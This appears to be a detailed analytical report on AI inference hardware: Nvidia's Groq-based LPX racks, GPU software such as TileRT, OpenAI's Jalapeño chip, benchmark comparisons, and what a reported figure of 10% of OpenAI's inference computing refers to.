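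The suit over what Groq's shareholders received and the Justice Department's competition investigation could each still reveal more about OpenAI's talks with Groq. A large contract with OpenAI would have made Groq more valuable, so a judge deciding whether the price was fair might consider how close the two companies were to signing one.

### The Wall Street Journal's report of 27 February

Two months after the deal, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia would soon present an inference platform built with Groq's technology. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, OpenAI had received early access to the new chip, would be one of its first adopters and wanted to use it for Codex.

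The Journal was right about the product, which Nvidia presented at its annual conference on 16 March. Its claim about OpenAI has not been confirmed to the same degree. If it is correct, OpenAI would still get Groq's technology after the Groq deal, but a little later, from the supplier it already depended on most, and with less room to bargain. Early access would also let OpenAI's engineers test whether the chip suited their models before the company bought many chips.

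### What the rack contains

The product is called Groq 3 LPX. Each rack holds 256 new LPUs, and each LPU has about twice the memory and bandwidth of Groq's original chip. These are the main figures NVIDIA gives:

| | One LPU | One LPX rack |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 0.5 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 150 TB/s | 40,000 TB/s |
| Bandwidth of links between LPUs | 2.5 TB/s | 640 TB/s |

The rack also has 12 terabytes of ordinary memory, but its speed comes from the SRAM. At one byte per weight, the hypothetical 100-billion-weight model from earlier would fit in one rack's SRAM with 28 gigabytes to spare. A trillion-weight model would need eight racks, or 2,048 chips. Nvidia designed LPX to work alongside its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs with 20.7 terabytes of HBM.

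Spreading a model over hundreds of small chips makes communication between them critical. In most networks, a chip has to request a transfer, wait for the other chip to confirm it and sometimes wait again for a busy link. Groq's compiler avoids these steps because its advance schedule also sets when each piece of data leaves a chip, which link it takes and when it arrives. The hardware corrects for small differences between the chips' clocks, which would otherwise disrupt the schedule.

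Nvidia explained in August that an LPU can also start sharing its results as soon as it has 320 bytes of them, while it computes the rest. If Erdil is right that communication delay is the tighter limit on large GPU systems, Groq's scheduling may be as valuable to Nvidia as its fast memory.

### One token's route through the system

Each layer of a language model has two main parts: attention, which reads the user's own KV cache, and a feed-forward network, which processes the result with weights that are the same for every user. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are feed-forward networks, and they contain nearly all the weights. The Cryptonomist (2026) puts their share at 97.7% in DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese model.

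Nvidia's main plan for large models gives attention to the GPUs and the feed-forward networks to the LPUs. A request would go through the system like this:

1. The Rubin GPUs read the prompt and store its KV cache in their HBM.
2. To write a token, the GPUs compute attention for the first layer, using the cache.
3. They send the result, a short list of numbers, across the network to the LPX racks.
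4. The LPUs run the feed-forward network, or the experts chosen for this token, and send the result back.
5. The GPUs compute attention for the second layer, and the exchange repeats until the last layer.
6. The system picks the next token, adds it to the answer and starts again from step 2.

A program called Dynamo directs the traffic and decides which requests go to which machines.

This division makes sense because larger batches make a GPU much more efficient at feed-forward work but hardly more efficient at attention, according to *Nvidia Inference*, a set of technical notes (jianyuh, 2026). An operator using only GPUs therefore uses large batches, which slow down answers, mainly to run the feed-forward networks efficiently. The LPUs take over the feed-forward work and can run it quickly for a few users at a time.

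The plan also works around SRAM's small capacity. The operator needs only enough LPUs to hold the weights, because the growing caches stay in the GPUs' much larger memory. Llama 3 405B needs a 16-gigabyte cache for 64,000 tokens. If it stored nothing else, a Vera Rubin rack could hold about 1,300 of these caches, while an LPX rack could hold eight.

The drawback is that every token has to cross the network many times. A model with 40 layers needs 40 round trips per token, as The Cryptonomist notes. At 400 tokens per second, that leaves 62.5 microseconds per layer for attention, the feed-forward network and both network crossings. At 1,000 tokens per second, it leaves 25 microseconds. The hypothetical 100-layer model would have only 10 microseconds per layer at that speed, about as long as Erdil estimated for a single exchange among GPUs in one server.

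Operators can ease this limit with speculative decoding, which can produce several tokens from one pass through the layers. They can also use a model with full attention in only some of its layers, which would need fewer exchanges because NVIDIA specifies one for each full-attention layer. The time GPUs take to read the cache also limits speed. One Rubin GPU needs about 0.7 milliseconds to read a 16-gigabyte cache, more than a quarter of the time available per token at 400 tokens per second. For very long contexts, the operator has to spread each cache over several GPUs.

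### Simpler ways to use the rack

When a model and its caches fit in the SRAM, the LPUs can do all the decoding. The GPUs process the prompt and send the cache to the LPUs once per turn, and nothing has to go back and forth for each token.

The LPUs can also write drafts for a large model that stays on the GPUs. In the earlier example of speculative decoding, a GPU took 4 milliseconds to draft four tokens and 12.5 to check them, which gave about 179 tokens per second. If LPUs did the drafting in almost no time, and the network added no delay, the same GPU would reach about 236 tokens per second. Faster drafting also makes longer drafts worthwhile. With eight tokens per draft and the same 80% acceptance rate, the GPU would reach about 333 tokens per second.

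But the GPU still has to fetch the large model's weights from memory for every check, which limits the speed. With 80% acceptance, even an endless draft would yield an average of only five tokens per check, so the speed could never exceed 400. Drafting is easier to set up than splitting every layer, because only the drafted tokens and the check results cross the network.

### Comparing like with like

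LPX's advantage in memory bandwidth depends heavily on the comparison. The table uses Nvidia's figure of 22 terabytes per second for a Rubin GPU, which Nvidia also uses for its rack total. The ratios would be about 15% higher with the figure of 19.2 terabytes per second that Nvidia has published elsewhere.

| Comparison | Groq-based hardware | GPU hardware | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LPU and one Rubin GPU | 150 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 7 |
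| One LPX rack and one Vera Rubin rack | 40,000 TB/s | 1,600 TB/s | 25 |
| One LPX rack and one Rubin GPU | 40,000 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 1,800 |

The last ratio, which sounds the most impressive, compares 256 chips with one. The figure of 25 is the most useful to buyers because they order whole racks, but it doesn't account for differences in price or power. Buyers also give up capacity, since the GPU rack holds about 160 times as much data as the other, according to NVIDIA's figures.

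### The claim of 35 times the throughput

Nvidia's main claim is that Vera Rubin and LPX together deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of its own GB200 NVL72, a rack of Blackwell GPUs. In its March post, Nvidia gives this figure for a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters and a context of 400,000 tokens, when each user receives 400 tokens per second. CRN attributes the same ratio to Buck, but for a 1-trillion-parameter model at 500 tokens per second.

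CRN also reports that the combined racks produce 300 tokens per second for every megawatt. That must be a mistake, because serving a single user at 500 tokens per second would then take more than a megawatt. Nvidia labels the figure of 35 "projected performance subject to change" on its product page.

The ratio is so large partly because the older GPUs do badly at this speed. By the earlier estimate for a trillion-weight model, eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs would give ten users 98 tokens per second each. At 400 tokens per second each, the same GPUs could serve fewer than two users, so any system that serves a reasonable number of people at that speed will look many times better. The gap would be much smaller at 50 tokens per second, where GPUs can share each fetch among many users. NVIDIA advises customers to keep bulk work on the GPUs.

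The LPUs also account for only part of the improvement, since the comparison replaces Blackwell GPUs with Rubin ones as well. Nvidia estimates that Vera Rubin alone could bring in up to 5 times as much revenue per megawatt as GB200, and that adding LPX could double that to 10 times. In August, Nvidia claimed that Vera Rubin without LPX had up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the newer GB300 on a coding workload with 140,000 tokens of context, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production*. The workloads differ, so dividing one figure by the other wouldn't isolate the effect of the LPUs. Isolating it would require comparing Vera Rubin with and without LPX, on the same model and at the same speed.

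### 3,400 tokens per second

LPX has done very well in an outside test. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, with 100,000 tokens of context. The result was 3,382 with 10,000 tokens of context, so the longer context did not noticeably slow the model. Nvidia says the model ran without any loss of precision. In Nvidia's own test on coding questions, the median was 4,767 tokens per second.

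Nvidia called the result four times as fast as the nearest alternative. StorageReview points out that Artificial Analysis tested LPX through a private connection before its release, while the competing figures came from services open to the public. Some of the difference could therefore come from other customers' load on the public services and from how their operators ran them.

The test does show that Groq's approach to communication works on a full-sized system. Even at two bytes per weight, the rack could read all of Gemma's weights in under 2 microseconds. Each token took about 290 microseconds, so reading the weights took less than 1% of that time. Most of the rest presumably went to passing results between chips and to calculations that had to wait for one another. A system of 256 chips could not have come close to this speed if it had wasted time on each exchange.

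Frontier models, the most capable ones, are a much harder case. Gemma has 31 billion parameters and fits easily into one rack with a long cache, so the LPUs appear to have done all the decoding themselves. A model with a trillion parameters would need several racks, and under Nvidia's main plan the LPUs would exchange data with the GPUs at every layer. The Gemma test doesn't show how quickly those exchanges run.

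Gemma 4 31B also uses all its weights for every token, whereas most very large models are mixtures of experts. These models select experts for a token only when it reaches each layer, so Groq's compiler has to allow for choices that aren't known in advance. Nvidia says LPX can handle this, but its published speed for a 2-trillion-parameter model is another projection, based on an enlarged version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. The Gemma result is better evidence for using LPX to run draft models, which are small.

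The result also leaves out cost. Nvidia did not say how many users the rack could serve at this speed, and a rack that served only a few would be very expensive per token. Jon Peddie Research, which follows the chip industry, considers the economics of deployment and the range of supported models the larger test.

Programmers would gain substantially, but less than the headline speed suggests. Nvidia acknowledged that the most popular coding agents run at about 60 tokens per second, in line with the speeds measured for Codex. In the earlier example of a 20,000-token coding task, going from 50 tokens per second to 3,431 would make the whole task less than five times as fast. Nvidia's promise of coding "in minutes versus hours" would hold only for jobs in which the model spends nearly all the time generating tokens.

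### Who is using it?

Nvidia announced on 24 August 2026 that LPX was in full production, meaning that it was making the racks in quantity, though customers were not necessarily using them yet. Nebius, a cloud company, was the first to adopt it, but NVIDIA (2026) wrote only that Nebius "plans to bring" LPX to its inference service.

The next company to install LPX will be Groq, which says it will do so in its own cloud with help from the computer maker Dell. Groq will be buying from Nvidia a product based on technology that it licensed to Nvidia, and that its former engineers now develop there. Nvidia's announcements on the same day also mentioned CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, but for networking equipment and ordinary processors. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Introduces Groq 3 LPX, Highlights OpenShell for AI-Agent Security* (2026) reported that Nvidia was still promoting LPX at a conference in Washington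 on 1 December.

As of early December 2026, there was no public evidence that OpenAI was running any of its models on LPX. Nvidia did not name OpenAI among the adopters in August. In March, Buck had said Nvidia was working directly with AI developers that offer trillion-parameter models and would have more to share later in the year. That description fits OpenAI but also several of its competitors.

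OpenAI may be testing LPX privately, given the Journal's report of early access. But the faster service that Nvidia is publicly known to have given OpenAI, the Ultrafast tier of GPT-6 Astra, ran on Blackwell GPUs, the kind of chip that OpenAI had reportedly found too slow. Nvidia announced the tier five weeks after LPX entered full production.

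## Could GPUs, or another chip with external memory, have been fast enough?

The Ultrafast tier of GPT-6 Astra shows that OpenAI could get far more speed from Blackwell GPUs than Codex users were getting when its engineers complained. OpenAI hasn't published how many users each GPU serves at that speed, so benchmarks of open models are the best guide to the hardware's speed and its cost. In those benchmarks, GPUs could already give a user about four times Codex's usual speed in 2025, though at a high price per token. Better software has since raised their top speed, and OpenAI has designed an even faster chip that also uses external memory.

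### How to read a speed curve

InferenceX is an open-source benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs on chips from several makers. It was called InferenceMAX until *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) introduced a new version in February. In a common form of the test, each request has a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. SemiAnalysis varies the number of simultaneous requests and plots the results as a curve, with output speed per user on the horizontal axis and throughput per GPU or per megawatt on the vertical axis.

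A chip therefore has a range of speeds, and the operator picks one by deciding how many users share each machine. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's throughput from about 5,900 to 200. Users got answers ten times as fast, but each token cost about thirty times as much to produce.

The right end of the curve is the system's top speed, which it usually reaches when serving only one user or a few. Better hardware or software can lift the curve, which makes a given speed cheaper, or extend it to the right, which makes higher speeds possible. OpenAI's reported complaint could have been about the cost of a given speed or about the top speed. Near the right end of the curve, a system serves so few users that its throughput is tiny, and a newer system can therefore look a hundred times as good at that one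 speed.

### A threefold gain from software

In August 2026, SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, software meant to give Nvidia's GPUs the kind of speed that buyers go to Cerebras or Groq for. The test ran GLM-5, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters, on a server with eight Blackwell-generation B200 GPUs. TileRT served one user at a time. The table compares its output speeds, in tokens per second, with the best results from conventional software on any GPU.

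| Prompt and answer (tokens) | TileRT, one byte per weight | Conventional, one byte per weight | Conventional, half a byte per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 340 | 114 | 181 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 494 | 136 | 256 |

TileRT was 3 to 3.6 times as fast as conventional software with weights of the same size. It was also faster than conventional software that had half as much data to fetch. The conventional result of 114 came from B300 GPUs, which have the same memory bandwidth as the B200s, so faster memory can't explain the difference.

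Conventional software runs a model as thousands of small programs, called kernels, one after another. Each kernel has to start, wait for all its parts to finish and write its results to the GPU's external memory, where the next kernel reads them. These steps take little time compared with the useful work in a large batch, but with one user each kernel has so little to do that starting and stopping takes up much of the time.

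TileRT runs all of decode as a single program that starts once and stays on the GPU. Some parts of the chip fetch data while others calculate or exchange results, and intermediate results mostly stay inside the chip. TileRT can also give the GPUs in a server different jobs. For attention, one GPU selects which earlier tokens to consult and the other seven do the main calculation.

By the bandwidth formula, conventional software left much of the GPUs' potential speed unused. GLM-5 reads about 42 gigabytes per token at one byte per weight, and eight B200s can read 64 terabytes per second, so they could generate up to about 1,520 tokens per second even without speculative decoding. TileRT reached 22% of that limit with the longer prompt, while conventional software reached about 7%, assuming it also used eight GPUs.

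Neither system was close to the limit set by memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis also concludes that the shortfall comes from delays, some of which involve the memory. Bandwidth has risen two- or threefold with each generation of GPU, but the time between requesting data and starting to receive it has not improved. Reuters' explanation that external memory adds delay is therefore partly right, but it leaves out delays that software can remove.

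The extra speed reduces throughput per GPU. SemiAnalysis compared TileRT with a GB300 system that ran conventional software and gave 12 users 154 tokens per second each. TileRT's single user got 2.2 times that speed, but throughput per GPU fell by a third, from 240 tokens per second to 160. These throughput figures include prompt tokens. Judging from them, the 12 users seem to have shared about 64 GPUs, while TileRT's user seems to have had about 16, probably including a separate prefill server. In practice, one prefill server could support several TileRT servers, so a real service should need fewer GPUs per user.

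TileRT also works with only a few models, because engineers have to plan its single program in detail for each new model design. GLM-5 was already a generation old when SemiAnalysis published the test. The test prompts were also far shorter than the 119,000 tokens of context in a typical coding call. Still, Xiaomi and Z.ai both sell fast services that run on TileRT, using GPUs they already had.

OpenAI couldn't have based its choice of chip on a test from August 2026, but GPU software was improving quickly while it was looking for alternatives. In February 2026, NVIDIA reported that changes to its inference library had improved GB200's performance on low-latency work up to fivefold in four months. A GPU that seemed too slow or too expensive for fast service in October 2025 could have looked much better by the time Reuters published its story. OpenAI writes much of its own inference software,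 so it may have found some of these improvements earlier or missed others.

But software can't exceed the limit set by memory bandwidth. Without speculative decoding, a model that reads 70 gigabytes for every token could generate at most about 910 tokens per second on eight B200s. SemiAnalysis notes that Cerebras serves a model with 70 billion parameters faster than any eight-GPU server could.

### Newer GPUs make fast answers cheaper

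Short, separate requests don't represent Codex use well, so SemiAnalysis added AgentX, which replays recorded Claude Code sessions. The first set contained 393 sessions from SemiAnalysis staff (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026). In runs with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. The replay keeps the pauses while tools run, so it also tests whether a system can store users' KV caches and retrieve them.

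AgentX measures output speed and the wait for the first token, which took up about half of the model's time in a typical Codex call. Quilici and colleagues found that some systems with high throughput and decent output speed had a very long wait for the first token.

Nvidia has compared its GB300 racks with the previous generation, Hopper, on several workloads. In February, it claimed up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt, with the largest cost savings at low latency. In August, NVIDIA gave three more figures for GB300 against the H200, a Hopper GPU:

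- up to 40 times on DeepSeek R1, with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out
- up to 15 times on DeepSeek V4 Pro, with AgentX's coding sessions
- up to 80 times on Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, also on AgentX

All of these GPUs use HBM. Each GPU's memory bandwidth rose from 4.8 to 8 terabytes per second, far too little to explain the gains. Nvidia attributes them to the links that join 72 GPUs into one system, lower-precision arithmetic and better software. The figure of 80 probably also reflects a lack of tuning for the older chip. Quilici and colleagues write that neither Nvidia nor the developers of vLLM, a widely used inference program, had concentrated on tuning Kimi K3 for Hopper. They also found that the H200 was competitive with the B200 on performance per dollar when running DeepSeek V4 Pro for few simultaneous users.

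GB300's top speed on the Kimi K3 coding sessions was about 215 tokens per second, roughly 3.5 times the median speed in the Codex logs. SemiAnalysis considers Kimi K3 similar in size to Anthropic's largest model.

The first results for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, appeared in July 2026. The cloud company CoreWeave ran DeepSeek R1 on a pre-production rack and announced up to ten times the throughput per megawatt of GB200 at similar output speeds. The GB200 results dated from 2025, so they left out a year of software improvements. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compared CoreWeave's figures with GB300 results from July 2026, but without independently verifying CoreWeave's data.

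| Output speed per user (tokens/s) | Vera Rubin's throughput per megawatt, compared with GB300 |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 | About 2 times |
| 200 | About 4 times |
| 300 | 5.4 times |
| 350 | GB300 can't reach this speed |

The ratio at 300 tokens per second is high mainly because GB300 was at the very end of its curve. The same effect may explain the 30-fold lead over GB300 that Nvidia claimed in August. According to Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, that figure applies at 160 tokens per second per user and came from Nvidia's own run of AgentX with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed. In November, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) announced a more than tenfold gain per watt over the previous generation on MLPerf, a long-running industry benchmark.

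Top speed improved much less than throughput. In 2025, GB200 could give a user of DeepSeek R1 250 tokens per second, and Vera Rubin reached at least 350 in the July results. Rubin has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of Blackwell Ultra, but Ibarra and colleagues doubt that its memory responds to requests any sooner. Nvidia did reduce the number of messages that GPUs must exchange when they share data, which should help most with small batches.

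Fast inference has become considerably cheaper, however. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that Rubin can run DeepSeek R1 at 350 tokens per second for $4.18 per million output tokens, including the cost of the hardware, the data centre and electricity. OpenAI charges $80 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra in Fast mode. Astra may be much more expensive to run than DeepSeek R1, but the estimate suggests that fast service on GPUs need not be prohibitively expensive.

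### OpenAI's own chip uses external memory too

Jalapeño is an inference chip that OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of design work to the middle of 2024, well before OpenAI's reported search for faster hardware in 2025. OpenAI sent the finished design for manufacture, a step called tape-out, in November 2025. OpenAI says the project took nine months from the initial chip design, while Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members.

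OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, said in an interview with Lorica (2026), *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman originally wanted to lower the cost of inference. They had talked to many startups before they discussed a chip with Ho. By the time OpenAI (2026) announced its chip, Jalapeño, in June, it also wanted speed, with the throughput of the leading AI chips and latency "closer to the fastest specialized inference systems".

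Each Jalapeño chip has 216 gibibytes (about 232 gigabytes) of HBM4, the same generation of external memory that Rubin uses. TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026) reports that the memory sits in six stacks beside the processor. Its bandwidth is 15.4 terabytes per second, nearly twice that of Blackwell Ultra. OpenAI rates the whole package at 700 watts, half as much as a GB300.

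Jalapeño's designers tried to shorten the path between memory and processor. On a GPU, any core can read any part of the memory through a complicated shared system, which is flexible but slow to respond. Jalapeño divides its memory into slices and gives each group of cores quick access to its own slice. OpenAI's software places the weights and KV caches so that most of the data each core uses is nearby. A dedicated network combines the cores' partial results, and a more general network carries everything else.

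SRAM chips also keep data close to the arithmetic units that use it, so Jalapeño applies part of their approach to external memory. HBM is still physically limited because it connects to a processor along its edges. *RPU* (2026), a research paper on low-latency inference, explains that large chips have little edge for their area and proposes building a processor from many smaller pieces, which have more edge in total.

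Jalapeño's cores must also request data before they need it, and a good pattern of requests is hard to find. OpenAI uses Codex to write and tune much of this software. As with TileRT, one program contains the whole inference loop, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, so the chip avoids many of the delays between kernels.

OpenAI also decided against splitting inference work between two kinds of chip, as Nvidia does with its GPUs and LPUs. Jalapeño handles prefill, drafting and decode on the same chips, so the KV cache can stay where it is and OpenAI doesn't have to guess how many chips each stage will need.

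### The August results

OpenAI published its first measurements of Jalapeño on 25 August 2026 in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. It tested three open models with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and compared the results with Nvidia's GB200 or GB300. The throughput figures count both input and output tokens. Each cell gives Jalapeño's figure first, then the Nvidia system's. The last column multiplies OpenAI's peak figures per kilowatt by the rated power of each chip package.

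| Model and Nvidia system | Peak throughput per kilowatt (tokens/s) | Shortest time for a whole request | Top output speed (tokens/s) | Peak throughput per package (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, GB200 | 85,448 and 44,960 | 1.03 s and 1.80 s | 1,459 and 535 | 59,800 and 54,000 |
| DeepSeek R1, GB300 | 19,641 and 11,781 | 1.65 s and 5.99 s | 700 and 169 | 13,700 and 16,500 |
| Kimi K2.5, GB300 | 18,195 and 11,862 | 1.56 s and 5.31 s | 694 and 182 | 12,700 and 16,600 |

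Jalapeño had 1.5 to 1.9 times GB300's peak throughput per watt and 1.7 to 3.6 times lower latency. But GB300 had 20% more throughput per package on DeepSeek R1 and 30% more on Kimi K2.5. Throughput per watt would matter more to a company short of electricity, and Shan and colleagues say OpenAI is. GB300 would look better if chips or floor space were scarcer.

OpenAI divided throughput by each chip's rated power, not by the electricity it used during the test. Jalapeño drew no more than 550 watts in sustained use, so using that figure would have improved its score. OpenAI didn't give a sustained figure for the GPUs. Rated power also excludes cooling and other data centre equipment. Shan and colleagues included these and still found Jalapeño ahead of Blackwell at almost every speed.

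In the table, neither side uses speculative decoding. OpenAI also ran a comparison on DeepSeek R1 in which only GB300 used it. Jalapeño still had 2.2 times lower latency and 1.5 times the peak throughput per kilowatt, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). OpenAI expects speculative decoding to make Jalapeño three to five times as fast for each user.

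OpenAI's most dramatic result is 104 times GB300's throughput per kilowatt on DeepSeek R1. It applies at 169 tokens per second, GB300's top speed in the test, at which it was probably using about eight GPUs for a single user.

SemiAnalysis watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and SemiAnalysis did not run its full set of tests. Peddie therefore goes too far in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño* by saying that independent testing confirmed the efficiency figures. Jalapeño also had no AgentX results, which matters because systems that do well on short prompts can struggle with long coding sessions.

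TNW's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* points out that OpenAI did not test Jalapeño against Vera Rubin. Shan and colleagues compared the two using CoreWeave's July figures. They put Jalapeño ahead on output per megawatt and roughly level on output per dollar, even though only Rubin used speculative decoding. Both systems were at an early stage. OpenAI's engineers more than doubled Jalapeño's throughput at some speeds in less than two weeks, so a comparison from August could soon be out of date.

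Jalapeño also came too late to help Codex in early 2026. OpenAI planned to start using it in data centres by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the chips to be produced in late 2027.

### How much of the gap comes from memory?

External memory alone probably doesn't keep inference slow. Jalapeño, which uses HBM, generated about 700 tokens per second on models with 670 billion and a trillion parameters. That is close to the 750 that GPT-5.6 Sol reached on Cerebras, though Sol is a different model and may read more data for each token.

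GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark allows a more direct comparison because OpenAI has run it on both kinds of hardware. Shan and colleagues report a demonstration in which Jalapeño ran the model at 1.2 milliseconds per token, or about 830 tokens per second. On Cerebras, Spark generated more than 1,000 tokens per second. Running a laboratory demonstration is easier than serving real customers, and the two versions of the model may have differed. Even so, external memory reduced the speed at most modestly from what OpenAI had first advertised with Cerebras.

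Faster HBM explains some of Jalapeño's lead over GB300. Jalapeño has 1.9 times GB300's memory bandwidth, but it was 4.1 times as fast on DeepSeek R1. If both systems used the same number of chips, the remaining factor of about two came from the chip's design and software. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI has acknowledged that Jalapeño runs well below the speed its memory bandwidth would allow.

The table sets out the available evidence on each cause. The factors overlap, so multiplying them would exaggerate the total.

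| Change | Output speed (tokens/s) | Factor | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer users per GPU | From 61 in Codex to 250 on GB200 | 4 | Different models and much shorter prompts |
| Better GPU software | From 114 to 340 on GLM-5 | 3 | B300 and B200 GPUs |
| New chip that also uses HBM | From 169 on GB300 to 700 on Jalapeño | 4 | Includes faster memory and new software |
| SRAM in place of HBM | From 830 to over 1,000 on Spark | At least 1.2 | Demonstration against a live service |

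Codex users were getting about 61 tokens per second, while OpenAI's first Cerebras services offered 750 to 1,000, which is 12 to 16 times as fast. GPUs with TileRT reached 340 to 494 on GLM-5, a large open model, or about six to eight times Codex's speed. So smaller batches and better software can account for most of the gap, leaving a factor of roughly two or three for hardware. OpenAI's own models may be harder to run than GLM-5, but Astra's Ultrafast tier runs on Blackwell at up to eight times the Standard speed, which suggests a similar result.

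SRAM has a clearer advantage at higher speeds. SemiAnalysis puts Cerebras's CS-3 at about 2,000 tokens per second on the largest models, nearly three times what Jalapeño reached without speculative decoding. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX reached about 3,400 tokens per second on a much smaller model. OpenAI would need speeds like these for some products, but the reports about Codex don't suggest that its users were asking for them.

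The Google chips behind Claude and Gemini also fit this reading because, like Nvidia's, they keep their main data in external memory (HBM). *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports a cost advantage for Google's latest chip, which delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 on one open model.

Cerebras already had working machines when it and OpenAI settled their terms in December 2025, and Spark was running on them two months later. None of the alternatives was as ready at the time. OpenAI had only just sent Jalapeño for manufacture, Vera Rubin was not yet shipping, and fast service on GPUs needed software that was still improving.

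## What does the 10% figure mean, and what became of OpenAI's dealings with Nvidia?

OpenAI wanted faster hardware to eventually handle about 10% of its inference computing, according to one anonymous person who spoke to Reuters. This is the only reported figure. Later summaries applied it to Nvidia's Groq-based platform, although Reuters never connected the two. Over the same months, OpenAI agreed to use far more Nvidia hardware than before, while Nvidia's promised investment in OpenAI shrank.

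### How the figure became attached to Groq's technology

On 2 February 2026, Reuters wrote that OpenAI needed new hardware that "would eventually provide about 10%" of its computing for inference. In the next sentence, Reuters named Cerebras and Groq as startups that had discussed faster chips with OpenAI. At that time, Nvidia had not yet presented any product built on Groq's technology.

On 27 February, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia would soon present such a product. Reuters' *Nvidia plans new chip to speed AI processing, WSJ reports* (2026) summarised the Journal's story and repeated some earlier Reuters reporting as background, including the 10% sentence. The phrase "new hardware" now appeared a few lines below "a new processor" that Nvidia was designing for OpenAI and others. Summaries merged the two into the claim that Nvidia's Groq-based platform would supply about 10%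 of OpenAI's inference computing.

Neither Reuters article makes that claim. The news about the platform came from the Journal's sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. The 10% figure came from one Reuters source more than three weeks earlier. Reuters' summary of the Journal's story contains no percentage, and the second article adds no evidence for the figure because it only repeats what the same source said. That person may have had a future Nvidia product in mind, since Nvidia had licensed Groq's technology in December. Even then, the 10% would presumably cover all the fast hardware OpenAI wanted, including Cerebras's, so Groq's share would be smaller.

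On the day of the Journal's story, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced that the company would use 3 gigawatts of "dedicated inference capacity" from Nvidia, along with 2 gigawatts for training on Vera Rubin. Zuhair (2026) guessed in *OpenAI Is Set to Be the Biggest Customer*, an article for Wccftech, that the 3 gigawatts would probably come from the Groq-based product, but the headline presented this as fact. The headline also called OpenAI the biggest customer, while the Journal had called it "one of the largest customers". OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Groq. Some of the 3 gigawatts may come from Groq 3 LPX racks, since Nvidia designed them to work beside Vera Rubin, but neither company has given an amount.

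### A tenth of what?

The source gave no date, and OpenAI's plans were changing quickly. In February, OpenAI told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a company presentation had raised the figure to about $856 billion by July, but cautions that the later figure may include more kinds of infrastructure. If OpenAI needed a fixed amount of fast hardware, equal to 10% of the February plan, that amount would be 7% of the July plan.

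It is also unknown whether the 10% of "inference computing" is measured in tokens, electricity, chips or money. Chip count is the least useful measure, because one Cerebras wafer costs about as much as 16 GPUs by SemiAnalysis's estimate. In a fleet of 96 GPUs and 4 wafers, the wafers would be 4% of the chips but 40% of the cost.

Electricity and tokens can differ even more. Suppose fast hardware uses a share p of the electricity and produces r times as many tokens per megawatt as the rest of the fleet. Its share of the tokens is

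- p × r ÷ (p × r + 1 − p)

The table shows both ways of reading the 10%.

| Tokens per megawatt, compared with the rest of the fleet | Share of tokens, if it uses 10% of the power | Share of power, if it produces 10% of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times as many | 16% | 6% |
| The same | 10% | 10% |
| Half as many | 5% | 18% |
| A fifth as many | 2% | 36% |
| A thirtieth as many | 0.4% | 77% |

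The last row is plausible. In the SemiAnalysis example of a speed curve, making each user's answers ten times as fast cut a GPU's throughput about thirtyfold. A company that ran its fast service that way could use 10% of its power to produce fewer than one in 200 of its tokens. But new hardware isn't necessarily less efficient. In OpenAI's tests, its own chip, Jalapeño, beat Nvidia's GB300 on peak throughput per kilowatt by roughly the margin in the first row.

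### Why the known capacity doesn't settle the matter

Companies usually announce capacity in megawatts or gigawatts, so power is the easiest unit to check. OpenAI has committed to 750 megawatts from Cerebras, with an option that would bring the total to 2,000. According to *AI*, a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026), OpenAI told investors in April that it planned to have 30 gigawatts of total capacity by 2030. In August, Nvidia put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to its hardware at about 12 gigawatts. Cerebras's share varies widely depending on which of these figures are used.

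| Measured against | Cerebras's share with 750 MW | Cerebras's share with 2,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras plus Nvidia's 3 GW for inference | 20% | 40% |
| Cerebras plus all 12 GW of Nvidia hardware | 6% | 14% |
| The 30 GW planned for 2030 | 2.5% | 7% |

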